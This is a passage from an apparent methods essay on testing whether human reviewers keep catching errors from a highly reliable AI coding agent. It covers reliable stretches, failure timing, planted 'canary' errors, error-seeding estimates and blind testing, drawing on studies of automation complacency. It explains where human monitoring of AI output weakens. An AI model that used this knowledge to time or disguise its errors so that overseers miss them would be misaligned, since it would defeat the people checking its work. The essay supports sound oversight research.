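Testers can measure the stretch in outputs, hours or weeks. These measures stay in proportion at a normal pace, but not if testers speed up the work to save time. If they fit the code reviewer's 2,000 changes into one week, at 400 a day, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each change instead of seven minutes. A low hit rate might then be due to hurry, and the test would leave out the familiarity that grows slowly over six weeks. Keeping the ordinary pace and accepting a shorter stretch is safer than speeding up the work to reach a large number of outputs. Overseers should also keep their other duties during the stretch, because complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

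The right length for the reliable stretch depends on how long the model is likely to run without a serious error in real use. An agent that averages one serious error per 500 changes, at random, has only about a 2% chance of completing 2,000 changes without one. Its reviewers will rarely see a reliable run that long, so their employer would learn more from a test with a stretch of a few hundred changes. If the agent averages one serious error per 20,000 changes, it has about a 90% chance of completing 2,000 without one, and the 2,000-change test is the relevant one.

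Testing one length gives only one point on the curve p(n), and nobody can tell in advance what shape the curve will have for a given job. Testers can begin to see the shape by using separate groups of reviewers at 20, 200 and 2,000 changes. If the three hit rates were 85%, 55% and 50%, most of the loss would happen within the first three working days, and later tests of similar work could use a three-day stretch. If the rates were 85%, 80% and 50%, a three-day test would miss most of the loss.

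Most laboratory studies have been short. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran three sessions in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Thackray and Touchstone thought the two hours they used were too short to settle the matter, and wrote that definitive answers might require long field studies with rare failures in real or highly realistic conditions.

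A cheaper field study would recruit reviewers who have already worked with the agent for six weeks. The testers then don't have to pay for the reliable stretch, and the reviewers' trust has grown under real conditions. But the testers didn't control the agent's record, so some of the 2,000 changes may have been wrong without anyone noticing, and some reviewers may have fixed errors without reporting them.

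### How accurate the model should be before the onset

An error-free stretch gives the cleanest result, because the overseer has seen no errors before the failure. It also takes a lot of work, since someone has to verify every output before the overseer sees it, and even careful checking will miss a few errors.

One accidental error in the fifth week could undo much of the effect of the four reliable weeks before it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had people manage faults in a space capsule's simulated life-support system, with an automated aid that diagnosed the faults. Failures of the aid affected people in the study more strongly than the experience of it working reliably did.

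Before the test begins, testers can set a rule to exclude every reviewer who receives an accidental error, whether or not they notice it. Reviewers who notice one no longer have a clean history, but excluding only them would make the hit rate at the planned failure too low, because they are probably the most attentive. If the accidents fall on reviewers at random, excluding everyone who receives one should leave a group about as attentive as the original.

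A slightly imperfect stretch is often more realistic, since few agents write 2,000 flawless changes. But if one change in 50 is wrong, the stretch will contain about 40 errors before the planned failure, so one more error wouldn't mark the onset. Testers can instead make the new error much more serious than the earlier ones, and the hit rate then measures how often reviewers catch the first serious failure after a run of small faults. Or they can raise the error rate and see whether the reviewer notices that the agent has become worse, which is a different task because the reviewer has to compare many outputs over time.

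The 1993 flight simulation showed that steady but mediocre automation can also produce complacency. But an experiment meant to reproduce the experience of overseeing a very reliable model still needs a stretch with almost no errors, because frequent errors give the overseer regular practice at catching them.

### Whether the onset should be fixed or random

If the failure comes at change 2,001 for every reviewer, the testers get an estimate of p(2,000) alone. But reviewers may guess when it is coming. Those who know that the study lasts six weeks may look harder in the last few days, and a reviewer who catches the failure may tell a colleague who hasn't reached it yet.

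A fully random onset prevents reviewers from guessing when the failure will start, but it also gives each of them a reliable stretch of a different length, n. The overall hit rate then averages over many values of n. If some reviewers meet the failure after 50 changes and others after 1,950, an average of 65% could hide a steep fall in the hit rate between the two.

Starting the failure at a random point within a narrow window avoids most of both problems. The testers could draw a number between 1,900 and 2,100 for each reviewer, which spreads the failures over about three working days. Molloy and Parasuraman followed the same principle when they used ten-minute windows at the start and end of a session. The testers should draw the numbers before the test begins, so that nobody can delay the failure for a reviewer who seems unusually alert.

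The overseer should see more of the model's work after the failure. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified. Except in the error-free control groups, one classification was wrong, and it came first, last or at a random point between. The participants then rated their trust in the system, and both the timing and the severity of the error affected the ratings. An error on the last image follows the longest run of correct classifications, but it is also the freshest in memory when participants rate the system, and ratings alone can't separate the two effects. A detection test avoids this problem because it records whether the overseer flags the failure instead of asking for a rating. But its result can still depend on how soon after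 the failure it ends. A reviewer may approve a change, feel uneasy about it and return an hour later, and if the test has ended by then, the testers will count a late detection as a miss.

### One error or a lasting change

A single error is simple to score because the reviewer either flags it or doesn't. It is also easier to contain because the testers only have to intercept one bad change before it reaches customers. But many real failures continue after the first error. After a faulty update, an agent might keep writing bad changes until someone stops it, and an employer would want to know how many pass review.

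Suppose that half of the reviewers catch the first wrong change. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- Every reviewer has an even chance of catching each error, independently of the others. By the fourth error, about 94% of reviewers will have caught at least one.
- Half of the reviewers read every change and catch every error, while the rest approve everything unread. By the fourth error, still only 50% will have caught one.

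A single error is not enough to tell these cases apart, and they call for different responses. The company will soon discover a lasting fault in the first case, but in the second, half of its reviewers provide no protection however long the fault continues.

Testers should calculate p(n) from the first error alone and use the later ones to describe how long the fault survives. A reviewer who caught the first error now distrusts the agent, as Thackray and Touchstone's students probably did. Reviewers who missed it may trust the agent as much as before, but as a group they are less attentive than average. In the second case above, their hit rate on the next error is zero.

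When a model already makes some errors, a lasting change means a higher error rate, which people need time to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first learned the aid's reliability, either 75% or 90%, in training that usually lasted 60 trials. For the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or was lowered by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. Participants checked the individual results and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become permanently worse. Each person completed 12 of these scenarios.

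The researchers used these reports to calculate a detection threshold, the loss of reliability at which half of the scenarios would have produced a report by a given trial.

| Trials since training | Threshold, aid initially 75% reliable | Threshold, aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
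| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The thresholds for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no participant experienced a loss of more than 10 points. The two columns differ clearly only at 80 and 100 trials, where people needed a larger loss before they reported a problem with the aid that had started out better.

People had a higher threshold when the aid had started at 90% than at 75% because they were more reluctant to press the button, but they were better at telling decline from no decline. According to the fitted curves, by trial 100 a typical participant reported a decline that hadn't happened in 31% of scenarios with the 75% aid and 9% with the 90% aid. With a real loss of 5 points, they reported a decline in 68% and 55% of scenarios. If the reports at zero loss count as false alarms, d′ is about 1.0 for the 75% aid and 1.5 for the 90% aid.

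Overseers may discriminate better when accuracy starts higher because the same drop then causes a larger proportional increase in errors. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors per 100 trials by half, from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by a fifth, from 25 to 30, which is harder to distinguish from bad luck. A test of a lasting change also needs a group for whom nothing changes. Otherwise, the threshold will mix how well overseers detect a change with how readily they report one.

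These participants also knew that a decline was possible, watched for one and had a button for reporting it. Reviewers who don't expect the agent to change would probably need a larger decline or more time to notice it.

### Sudden or gradual failure

A sudden failure starts at an exact point, so testers know when to start measuring how long reviewers take to notice. It is the natural choice for simulating a faulty update. If the agent gets worse gradually, a reviewer who corrects the first small errors one at a time may never conclude that it is declining.

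The testers might let the share of wrong changes rise from 1% in the first week after the reliable stretch to 2% in the second and 4% in the third. At 335 changes a week, that is about 3, 7 and 13 wrong changes. A reviewer who raises the alarm at the end of the second week has reviewed about ten wrong changes. If the agent had jumped straight to 4%, the reviewer would have reached ten by the fourth day. To find out whether a gradual decline is itself harder to notice, testers should compare reviewers who face gradual and sudden declines after equal numbers of errors as well as after equal times.

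They should also record separately whether a reviewer flags a change as wrong and whether the reviewer reports that the agent's work in general has deteriorated. A reviewer who rejects all ten wrong changes but never reports the trend has protected the customers so far, though the company still doesn't know that the agent is failing.

Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for either response. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people judge over 300 trials whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with a recommendation from an automated aid. The aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in ten-point steps for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another. Trust declined in both groups, even though the second group's aid was improving. Trust rose along with reliability only when the aid started at 70%.

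Two later experiments with the same task found even less connection. In Holland, Perry and Neyedli's *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), 80 people gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their mind. Their trust didn't follow the aid's reliability in either direction, but their behaviour did slightly. When the aid was getting worse, the share of disagreements in which people switched to its answer fell by an estimated three percentage points per step, or about 15 points as the aid went from perfect to no better than a coin toss. This fall was at the edge of statistical significance, although the difference between the two groups was clear.

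This might be partly because people couldn't tell when the aid was wrong. The images were split 51 to 49, and nobody told the participants the correct answers. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore gave the correct answer after every trial, but trust still stayed level. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with a poor one, even though by the end the perfect aid had become poor and the poor one perfect.

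In all three experiments, participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability as it moved between 50% and 100%, except in the group whose aid started at 70%. Accuracy that follows the aid's doesn't show that participants noticed the change, because someone who copied every recommendation without noticing anything would also go from 100% correct to 50% correct. A designer who wants to know whether overseers detect a gradual failure has to record what they flag or report.

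The colour task differs greatly from code review. Each trial took seconds, the participants in the two later experiments were online workers, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The results are still a reason not to treat a fall in reviewers' weekly ratings of their trust in the agent as evidence that they have noticed its decline.

### Wrong output or missing output

A model can fail by producing something wrong or by leaving out something it should have produced. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two at the first failure. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated environmental process. An automated aid worked perfectly for several trials, then failed without warning. It gave one group no advice ("automation gone") and another group incorrect advice ("automation wrong"). A control group never had an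 aid.

Wickens and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses much more than missing advice did. People whose advice was missing took longer and were somewhat less accurate. They attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the milder effect of missing advice to complacency. Earlier comparisons of this kind were flawed because people expected one kind of error more than the other. The researchers avoided this by making each error the first that its group had encountered.

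A test with wrong outputs will therefore probably find more misses. It is also the more relevant test for most overseers, since their job is to judge what the model produces. The size of the effect is hard to predict. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with the life-support simulation, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it hadn't fully checked it. But Manzey and colleagues' own results suggest that people can also look at the contradicting evidence and discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

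If a code agent delivers no change at all, the reviewer has nothing to review and there is little to test. A harder case is a change that lacks one necessary thing, such as a new page for customers' records with no permission check. Every line in the change is correct, so the reviewer has to remember what ought to be there. It is doubtful whether the milder effect of "automation gone" applies here, because a missing recommendation may be much easier to notice than a missing line of code. Testers who care about both deleted checks and checks that were never written should give the deleted check to some reviewers and the unwritten one to others, and report the hit rates separately.

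A model can also fail by not reporting something it should have. Thackray and Touchstone's aid failed to announce a conflict, so the students had no faulty output to inspect and could find the conflict only by watching the traffic. An agent that scans a company's code for security flaws can fail in the same way. If its overseer reads only the reports it files, even a careful overseer can't notice a missing one, so a test with missing reports would measure a flaw in the working arrangement rather than the overseer's vigilance.

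Errors can also differ in degree and direction. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures in automated systems, describes a 1967 experiment by Miller and Elkind. They changed either the size or the sign of a control system's gain, which determines how strongly and in which direction the system responds. Similarly, a permission check might let in a few people too many, or it might admit exactly the people it should exclude. The reversed check causes trouble as soon as anyone uses the page, so a tester who plants only reversals will learn little about a slightly too permissive check, which could go unnoticed for a year.

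### Practice sessions and matched difficulty

Overseers need some training before the stretch begins, but the obvious method, showing them plenty of errors, can distort the result in two ways.

Practice with errors can inflate the later hit rate. Reviewers who have just seen the agent make 20 mistakes know that it is fallible and what its mistakes look like. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Frequent errors in practice may also lower the criterion for a while, as frequent prohibited items did for the airport officers. Some of this would probably wear off over six weeks of correct work, but it might not over a single afternoon.

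Testers can also overestimate how much a long reliable stretch lowers detection if they use the practice score as the baseline. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of errors in a practice session where one change in five is wrong. A separate group, with no such session, meets its first failure after 20 correct changes and catches 65%. A third group meets it after 2,000 and catches 50%. The third group scores 35 percentage points below practice, but the second group was already 20 points below after only 20 changes. Those 20 points have more to do with how common errors were in practice than with the long reliable stretch. Molloy and Parasuraman's comparison of 83% in practice with 58% under automation has a similar weakness, because the two figures come from different conditions and practice always came first.

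It is better to train reviewers on changes by other authors and take the baseline from a separate group who see the failure early. Both groups should get the same training and instructions. If the company normally tells its reviewers that the agent can make mistakes, the testers should tell them this in the same words. A stronger warning, or a reminder just before the failure, would make the reviewers more careful than they are at work.

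An early failure and a late one must also be equally hard to detect. Suppose fresh reviewers catch 85% of deleted permission checks but only 50% of dates saved in the wrong time zone. If the early group gets the deleted check and the late group gets the wrong time zone, the hit rate will fall by 35 points even if six weeks of correct output had no effect on the reviewers. The simplest solution is to use the same error at both points, with different reviewers. Using two errors is safer, in case reviewers find one of them easier late in the test for some unrelated reason, but it takes four groups so that each error appears both early and late.

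The same error may become easier or harder to notice over time. After six weeks the reviewers know the code better, which could make a deleted check easier to spot, or they may be tired at the end of a quarter. Among Thackray and Touchstone's students who had the aid, detections fell from 20 of 20 early on to 15 of 20 near the end. A tester who saw only this group might have blamed reliance on the aid, but detections also fell from 20 to 16 in the group without it. Most of the fall therefore came from something that affected both groups, whether fatigue or a harder case.

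A code-review test can use the same kind of control. While the main group reviews the reliable agent's changes, a comparison group spends the six weeks reviewing changes to the same code that contain errors at the usual rate for human programmers. Both groups then receive the same faulty change on the same day. If the comparison group catches it 90% of the time and the main group 50% of the time, the reliable stretch has lowered the catch rate by 40 percentage points. Comparing the main group only with fresh reviewers, who catch it 85% of the time, would understate the drop as 35 points, because fresh reviewers lack the knowledge of the code that both groups gained over the six weeks.

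## Making planted errors and deciding how often to insert them

Testers have to write the faulty change that ends the reliable stretch and insert it themselves, because if they wait for the agent to make a serious mistake, they can't choose the date or give several reviewers the same mistake. The result means little if the planted error is unlike the agent's real errors or turns out not to be an error at all. Planting errors often can also raise the hit rate that the test is meant to measure, because reviewers learn that errors are common and look harder.

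### Choosing and writing the errors

Testers should begin by listing the errors that would do real harm if a reviewer approved them, because testers without a list tend to plant whatever is easy to write. For the code reviewer, the list might include removed permission checks, wrongly rounded payments and passwords written to a log file. The company's incident records are a good source of examples.

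Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used such a list to test AI systems that review scientific papers. The list had 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 published papers, but the first set was so basic that the models caught nearly everything. Litvak then made the errors harder to catch by deleting text as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

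The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about reporting every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers left out unfavourable results. Litvak doesn't give the total number of omissions, so we can't calculate how often the systems caught them. Human reviewers may do better, but they also have nothing on the page to react to. Omissions therefore belong on the list of errors to plant, even though they take more thought to construct.

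The mix of planted errors affects the overall hit rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of altered lines and 30% of omissions. If testers plant equal numbers of each, the hit rate is 60%. But if four in five of the agent's real errors are omissions, reviewers would catch only 42% of its real errors. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the categories and says nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. When testers don't know the real mix either, they should report a separate hit rate for each kind.

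The quickest way to make an error is to take correct code and change one thing, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". Programmers call the result a mutant. Mutants may be too easy to catch. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review circuit designs written in code. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a mutant and a real bug that an AI code generator had produced. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they change a single visible symbol, whereas a generator's bug sits in code produced to look right. Mutants could be easier for human reviewers to catch too.

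The agent's own past mistakes, adapted to the current code, are the best material for planted errors. A very reliable agent will have made few, so testers may have to generate more. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) describes language models trained to turn a correct Python function into a faulty one. The training data was 5,007 pairs of functions, each containing a correct version and the faulty one that developers had left in production. Because the bugs in the training data had escaped developers' checks, errors generated this way are more promising than mutants, but an agent's errors may still look different.

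### Confirming that each error is wrong

The version with the planted error should differ from a correct version in one known way. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has testers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified reference and then introduce a single known fault. For the code reviewer, testers could save a working code change, then delete only the permission check from a copy. They should then confirm that an unauthorised user can open a customer's record in the faulty version but not in the original. Someone who didn't write the error should repeat this test.

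Even a careful check can let through planted errors that aren't errors. Mahmud kept a pair of designs only if the correct one passed a simulation and the faulty one failed it. Six of the 120 "faulty" designs still turned out to work properly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. Because of three of them, most models seemed to have a blind spot for bugs from one code generator, missing 30% to 50% of them. Once Mahmud removed the three, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs.

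A planted item can contain more errors than the testers intended. Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, prepare test cases and submit them as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a test case in which the staff had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs. Testers who trusted their answer key would have recorded the methamphetamine finding as a false alarm.

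### Removing telltale marks

Reviewers who recognise a planted error as a test will treat it differently from ordinary work. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the Houston analysts completed 901 test cases. In 40 of them, the analysts knew they were taking part in a special procedure. They recognised 51 of the other 861 as tests, or 6%. In the drugs section the rate was 11%. These rates may be too low, since they include only the cases that analysts reported recognising.

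Small details revealed which cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed their drug samples were almost identical. The quality staff started writing with their other hand, and supervisors in the drugs section started giving test cases to analysts who sat apart.

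Reviewers might recognise a planted code change because it lacks the agent's usual tests, arrives at an odd hour or has a summary in a human style. To keep the summary in the agent's style, testers can have the agent summarise the correct change before they delete a permission check from it. The summary will then describe a check that is no longer there, as it might if the agent had removed the check by accident. To look for other signs, testers can show ten planted errors and ten of the agent's real ones to people who know its work. If these people can tell them apart much more often than they would by chance, the planted errors still differ noticeably from the real ones.

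### Grading difficulty with fresh reviewers

Before the test, testers should give the planted errors to fresh reviewers, who haven't been through the reliable stretch and who know that errors are present. Their hit rate is a rough upper limit against which testers can judge any later decline. If fresh reviewers catch an error 85% of the time, a rate of 85% after six weeks is no sign of lost attention. Overseers may exceed this limit, because six weeks with the code may make an error easier to spot. Testers still need the group that meets the failure early. That group has no warning, so the gap between its hit rate and the fresh reviewers' rate shows how much a warning and frequent errors help.

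Testers should also show the fresh reviewers correct changes, to measure their false alarms, and ask them to explain each rejection. One model in Mahmud's study flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Errors that fresh reviewers catch 70% to 90% of the time are probably the most useful. If even an inattentive reviewer would see an error, the test will not show a decline in attention. If fresh reviewers catch only 20%, their catch rate has little room to fall. By the Houston laboratory's count, its analysts completed all 901 test cases satisfactorily, which may reflect good work, easy cases or generous scoring. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint processing. Testers should write down what counts as a miss before they see any results.

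*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 proficiency test in which about 280 firearms examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. The gun had fired none of the four. One bullet came from a different type of gun, and 98% of the examiners correctly ruled it out. For the other three, only 32% of answers were correct, 19% were false matches and the rest were "inconclusive". If the test had included only the easy bullet, it would have suggested that the examiners almost never make mistakes.

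Easy items are still useful as catch trials, which have known answers and check that a person is paying attention. In a hearing test, the tester sometimes plays no tone, and someone who reports one is probably guessing. Companies that pay online workers for small tasks mix in similar "gold questions". Failing an easy item is strong evidence that a person isn't paying attention, but passing shows only that they were attentive enough for an easy item. A reviewer who notices that the agent has deleted the whole login page may have only glanced at the change. Because an easy catch trial is also an error, it would end the reliable stretch, so testers should save it until after the first failure.

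*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of methods for checking online workers, reports that gold questions, which have known answers, are least dependable when one answer is far more common than the others. Overseeing a reliable AI model is an extreme case because almost all of its work is correct. If one change in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. Testers should therefore report the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately instead of a single percentage of correct decisions.

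Planted errors also become less useful as reviewers learn to recognize them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when a small pool of gold questions repeats, workers start to identify them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that workers can collude. Reviewers in the same office can tip each other off without meaning to. Testers should stop using an error once a team has seen it. If colleagues need to be tested on the same failure on different days, testers can put variants of it in different files, but they have to grade each variant separately.

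### Estimating the natural errors that reviewers missed

Planted errors can also help estimate how many of the agent's own errors got through. The method comes from software testing, where H. D. Mills suggested it in internal memoranda. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, compares it to the way biologists count fish. They release marked fish into a lake, make a catch and see what share of the marked fish it contains. If it contains three quarters of them, they assume that it also contains three quarters of the unmarked fish.

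Suppose testers plant 20 errors in the agent's changes. The reviewers find 15 of them, along with 6 natural errors that nobody planted. They have found 15/20, or 75%, of the planted errors. If they have also found 75% of the natural ones, the total number of natural errors is

6 × 20/15 = 8

and two natural errors remain undetected. The general formula is N = n × S/s, where S is the number of planted errors, s is the number of those that reviewers find, and n is the number of natural errors they find.

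With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%, which would put the natural total between about 7 and 12. The estimate also moves in jumps, since finding one more planted error would lower it to 7.5 and finding one fewer would raise it to 8.6.

The main weakness is the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to detect, and a larger sample would not remove it. If reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, the 6 natural errors they found come from a total of 20. The formula still gives 8, so the company would believe that 2 errors had escaped when 14 had. The estimate can also be too high if the planted errors are harder to detect than the natural ones.

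Mahmud's results show how large the mistake can be with mutants. The models caught 476 of 504 real bugs and 495 of 504 mutants, counting each review as a separate bug. Someone who had planted the mutants to estimate the number of real bugs would get 476 × 504/495, or about 485, and conclude that the models had missed 9 real bugs when they had missed 28.

The 1977 report suggests sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each category separately. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors are easy and reviewers find them all, while they find 5 of the 10 hard ones. If the 6 natural errors they find consist of 1 easy and 5 hard, the estimate is 1 × 10/10 + 5 × 10/5 = 11, compared with 8 from the combined figures. But as Litvak points out in proposing a similar correction, this method fails for kinds of error that nobody catches. If reviewers find no planted omissions and no natural ones, the formula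 becomes zero divided by zero, and the number of natural omissions could be anything.

### How planting changes the overseer

Suppose the agent makes one serious error in 1,000 changes and testers plant another three in every 100. The reviewer's work changes as follows:

| | Natural errors only | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 2,000 changes | 2 | 62 |
| Average run of correct changes between errors | 999 | About 31 |
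| Time between errors, at 67 changes a day | About 15 working days | About half a day |

Errors are now 31 times as common. The hit rate on the planted errors therefore estimates p(n) for n around 31, but the testers wanted to know p(n) for n in the hundreds or thousands. Ordinary practice in crowd work would cause the same problem. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. For 2,000 changes, that means about 45 planted errors, or more than one every working day.

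Experiments on visual search show that inserted targets change how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and showed the students where it was after each answer. In one experiment, this raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays from 68% to 76%.

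The benefit depended on which target the extra displays contained. When they always contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking may explain this. When there was no target, students looked at about as many shapes as before, but they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the extra displays usually contained. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps meeting planted permission errors may start each review by looking at permissions. The hit rate for those errors would rise, but the reviewer could still miss a payment that the agent has rounded wrongly. Mills's estimate would then also be too low, because planting would have made the planted kind of error easier to find than the rest.

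It is unclear whether inserted targets make people better at telling targets from other items or only more willing to report them. Becker and colleagues favour the first explanation, because hits rose and false alarms didn't. But false alarms were so rare in their experiments that a change in willingness to report targets could have gone unnoticed, as Thomson and colleagues argued about vigilance studies. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% by adding catch trials. In their more realistic experiment, hits and false alarms both rose, and the ability to tell targets from other images stayed about the same. They compared one observer who had catch trials with two who didn't, so the catch trials may not explain the whole difference. Under either explanation, inserted targets raise the hit rate, which is enough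 to spoil a measurement of its decline.

To measure how planting errors affects detection, testers can randomly assign reviewers to see either no planted errors or three in every 100 changes. After six weeks, both groups get the same faulty change. If 75% of the group with planted errors catch it and 50% of the other group do, planting has raised the hit rate by 25 percentage points. A company that plans to keep planting errors of this kind at this rate should expect 75%, while one that planted them only for the test should expect 50%.

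The group without planted errors needs many reviewers, because each provides only one result. Natural errors can also interrupt the reliable stretch. If one change in 1,000 contains a natural error, about 14% of reviewers would get through 2,000 changes without receiving such an error, compared with about 61% over 500 changes.

A cheaper compromise is to plant errors about as rarely as they occur naturally. If testers plant one error per 1,000 changes among 50 reviewers who each check 2,000, they get 100 results, while the error rate rises only from one to two in 1,000. In their mammography study, Evans and colleagues similarly added cancers slowly enough to keep them at about 1% of cases. This approach gives testers a useful average for the group, but they learn almost nothing about any one reviewer, who sees only two planted errors in six weeks.

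### Feedback and knowing about the tests

Testers also have to decide whether to tell reviewers, after each planted error, that it was a test and whether they caught it. Feedback is useful for training, but reviewers can also learn from it how common errors are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which people received feedback only during a short block with many targets. Like the airport officers, they stayed more willing to report targets in later blocks with few. According to Chen and Howe, the effect wears off over a few dozen trials. A code reviewer could review that many changes in less than a day, although nobody has shown that the effect fades at the same rate per code change.

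People's beliefs about how common targets are seem to matter more than the feedback. The meta-analysis describes an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. The participants then found more of the real targets. Becker and colleagues likewise conclude from their last experiment that inserted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

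Withholding feedback won't remove the effect of planting errors, because a reviewer who catches an error already knows about it. It does keep reviewers from learning about the errors they missed, so testers should withhold feedback until they have recorded the late failure. They also have to avoid giving feedback by accident. If a reviewer rejects a planted change and it disappears, the reviewer will guess that it was a test. The testers can instead send back the correct version they saved, as if the agent had fixed its mistake. If the reviewer approves the planted change, the screen should show it as accepted while the testers keep it out of the real product.

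People who know that a particular item is a test may also work more carefully. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 national study in which forensic laboratories received some samples identified as tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples. *Blind testing in firearms* likewise warns that accuracy in open tests may be inflated because analysts behave differently when they know they are being tested.

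Keeping the whole programme secret is often impossible, and employees may have a right to know about it. Chen and Howe told their participants about the catch trials because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. The participants still took longer to decide that an image had no target, averaging 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5 in one experiment. Telling people about inserted targets therefore doesn't cancel their effect. Testers can give every group the same general notice, well before the reliable stretch, that some future changes may be tests. The notice then can't explain a difference between the groups, though it may still raise both hit rates above what they would be at a company that never tests its reviewers.

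Rewarding reviewers for spotting tests makes the problem worse. Houston's analysts receive a coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a test case and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. This helps the quality staff find details that give test cases away, but Hundl and colleagues report that it made the analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. In a test of declining attention, such a reward would encourage reviewers to stay suspicious. It is better to ask reviewers at the end which changes they thought were tests, and to report the hit rate with and without those changes.

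### Planting errors in everyday oversight

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, or canaries, in agents' output during ordinary work. When an overseer misses one, the employer could give them a break, move them to another task or retrain them. A single miss is not enough reason to retrain someone, because even a fresh reviewer who catches 85% of canaries would miss about 9 of 60 over six weeks.

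The employer could wait to act until a reviewer has missed at least 7 of the last 20 canaries. If each canary is an independent trial, about 2% of reviewers whose hit rate is still 85% would miss that many, compared with about 94% of those whose hit rate has fallen to 50%. At three canaries per 100 changes, a reviewer sees 20 in about ten working days, but canaries that frequent may keep the reviewer alert. One canary per 1,000 changes would affect the reviewer much less, but collecting 20 results would take about 300 working days, too slow to catch a decline that develops in six weeks.

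Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Reviewers whose jobs depend on their canary scores will learn what canaries look like. If planted errors draw attention to their own kind, as Becker and colleagues found with letters, those scores could rise while reviewers miss as many other errors as before. An employer that relies on canaries should keep changing the kinds of error it plants, and occasionally test whether a group that has had no canaries for several weeks detects an unfamiliar error.

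## Inserted threat images in airport screening

Airports plant known errors in everyday work on a larger scale than any test of AI oversight is likely to reach. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts pictures of prohibited items into X-rays of real bags and records whether the officer checking the X-rays, called a screener, reports them. Like the planted code errors that Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, the pictures are meant both to keep people alert and to measure how alert they are.

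Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item past the screeners. Since the same screeners face covert tests and inserted images, researchers can check whether people who do well on the images also do well on real items. A company that plants errors in code would need a similar check before trusting the scores.

### How threat image projection works

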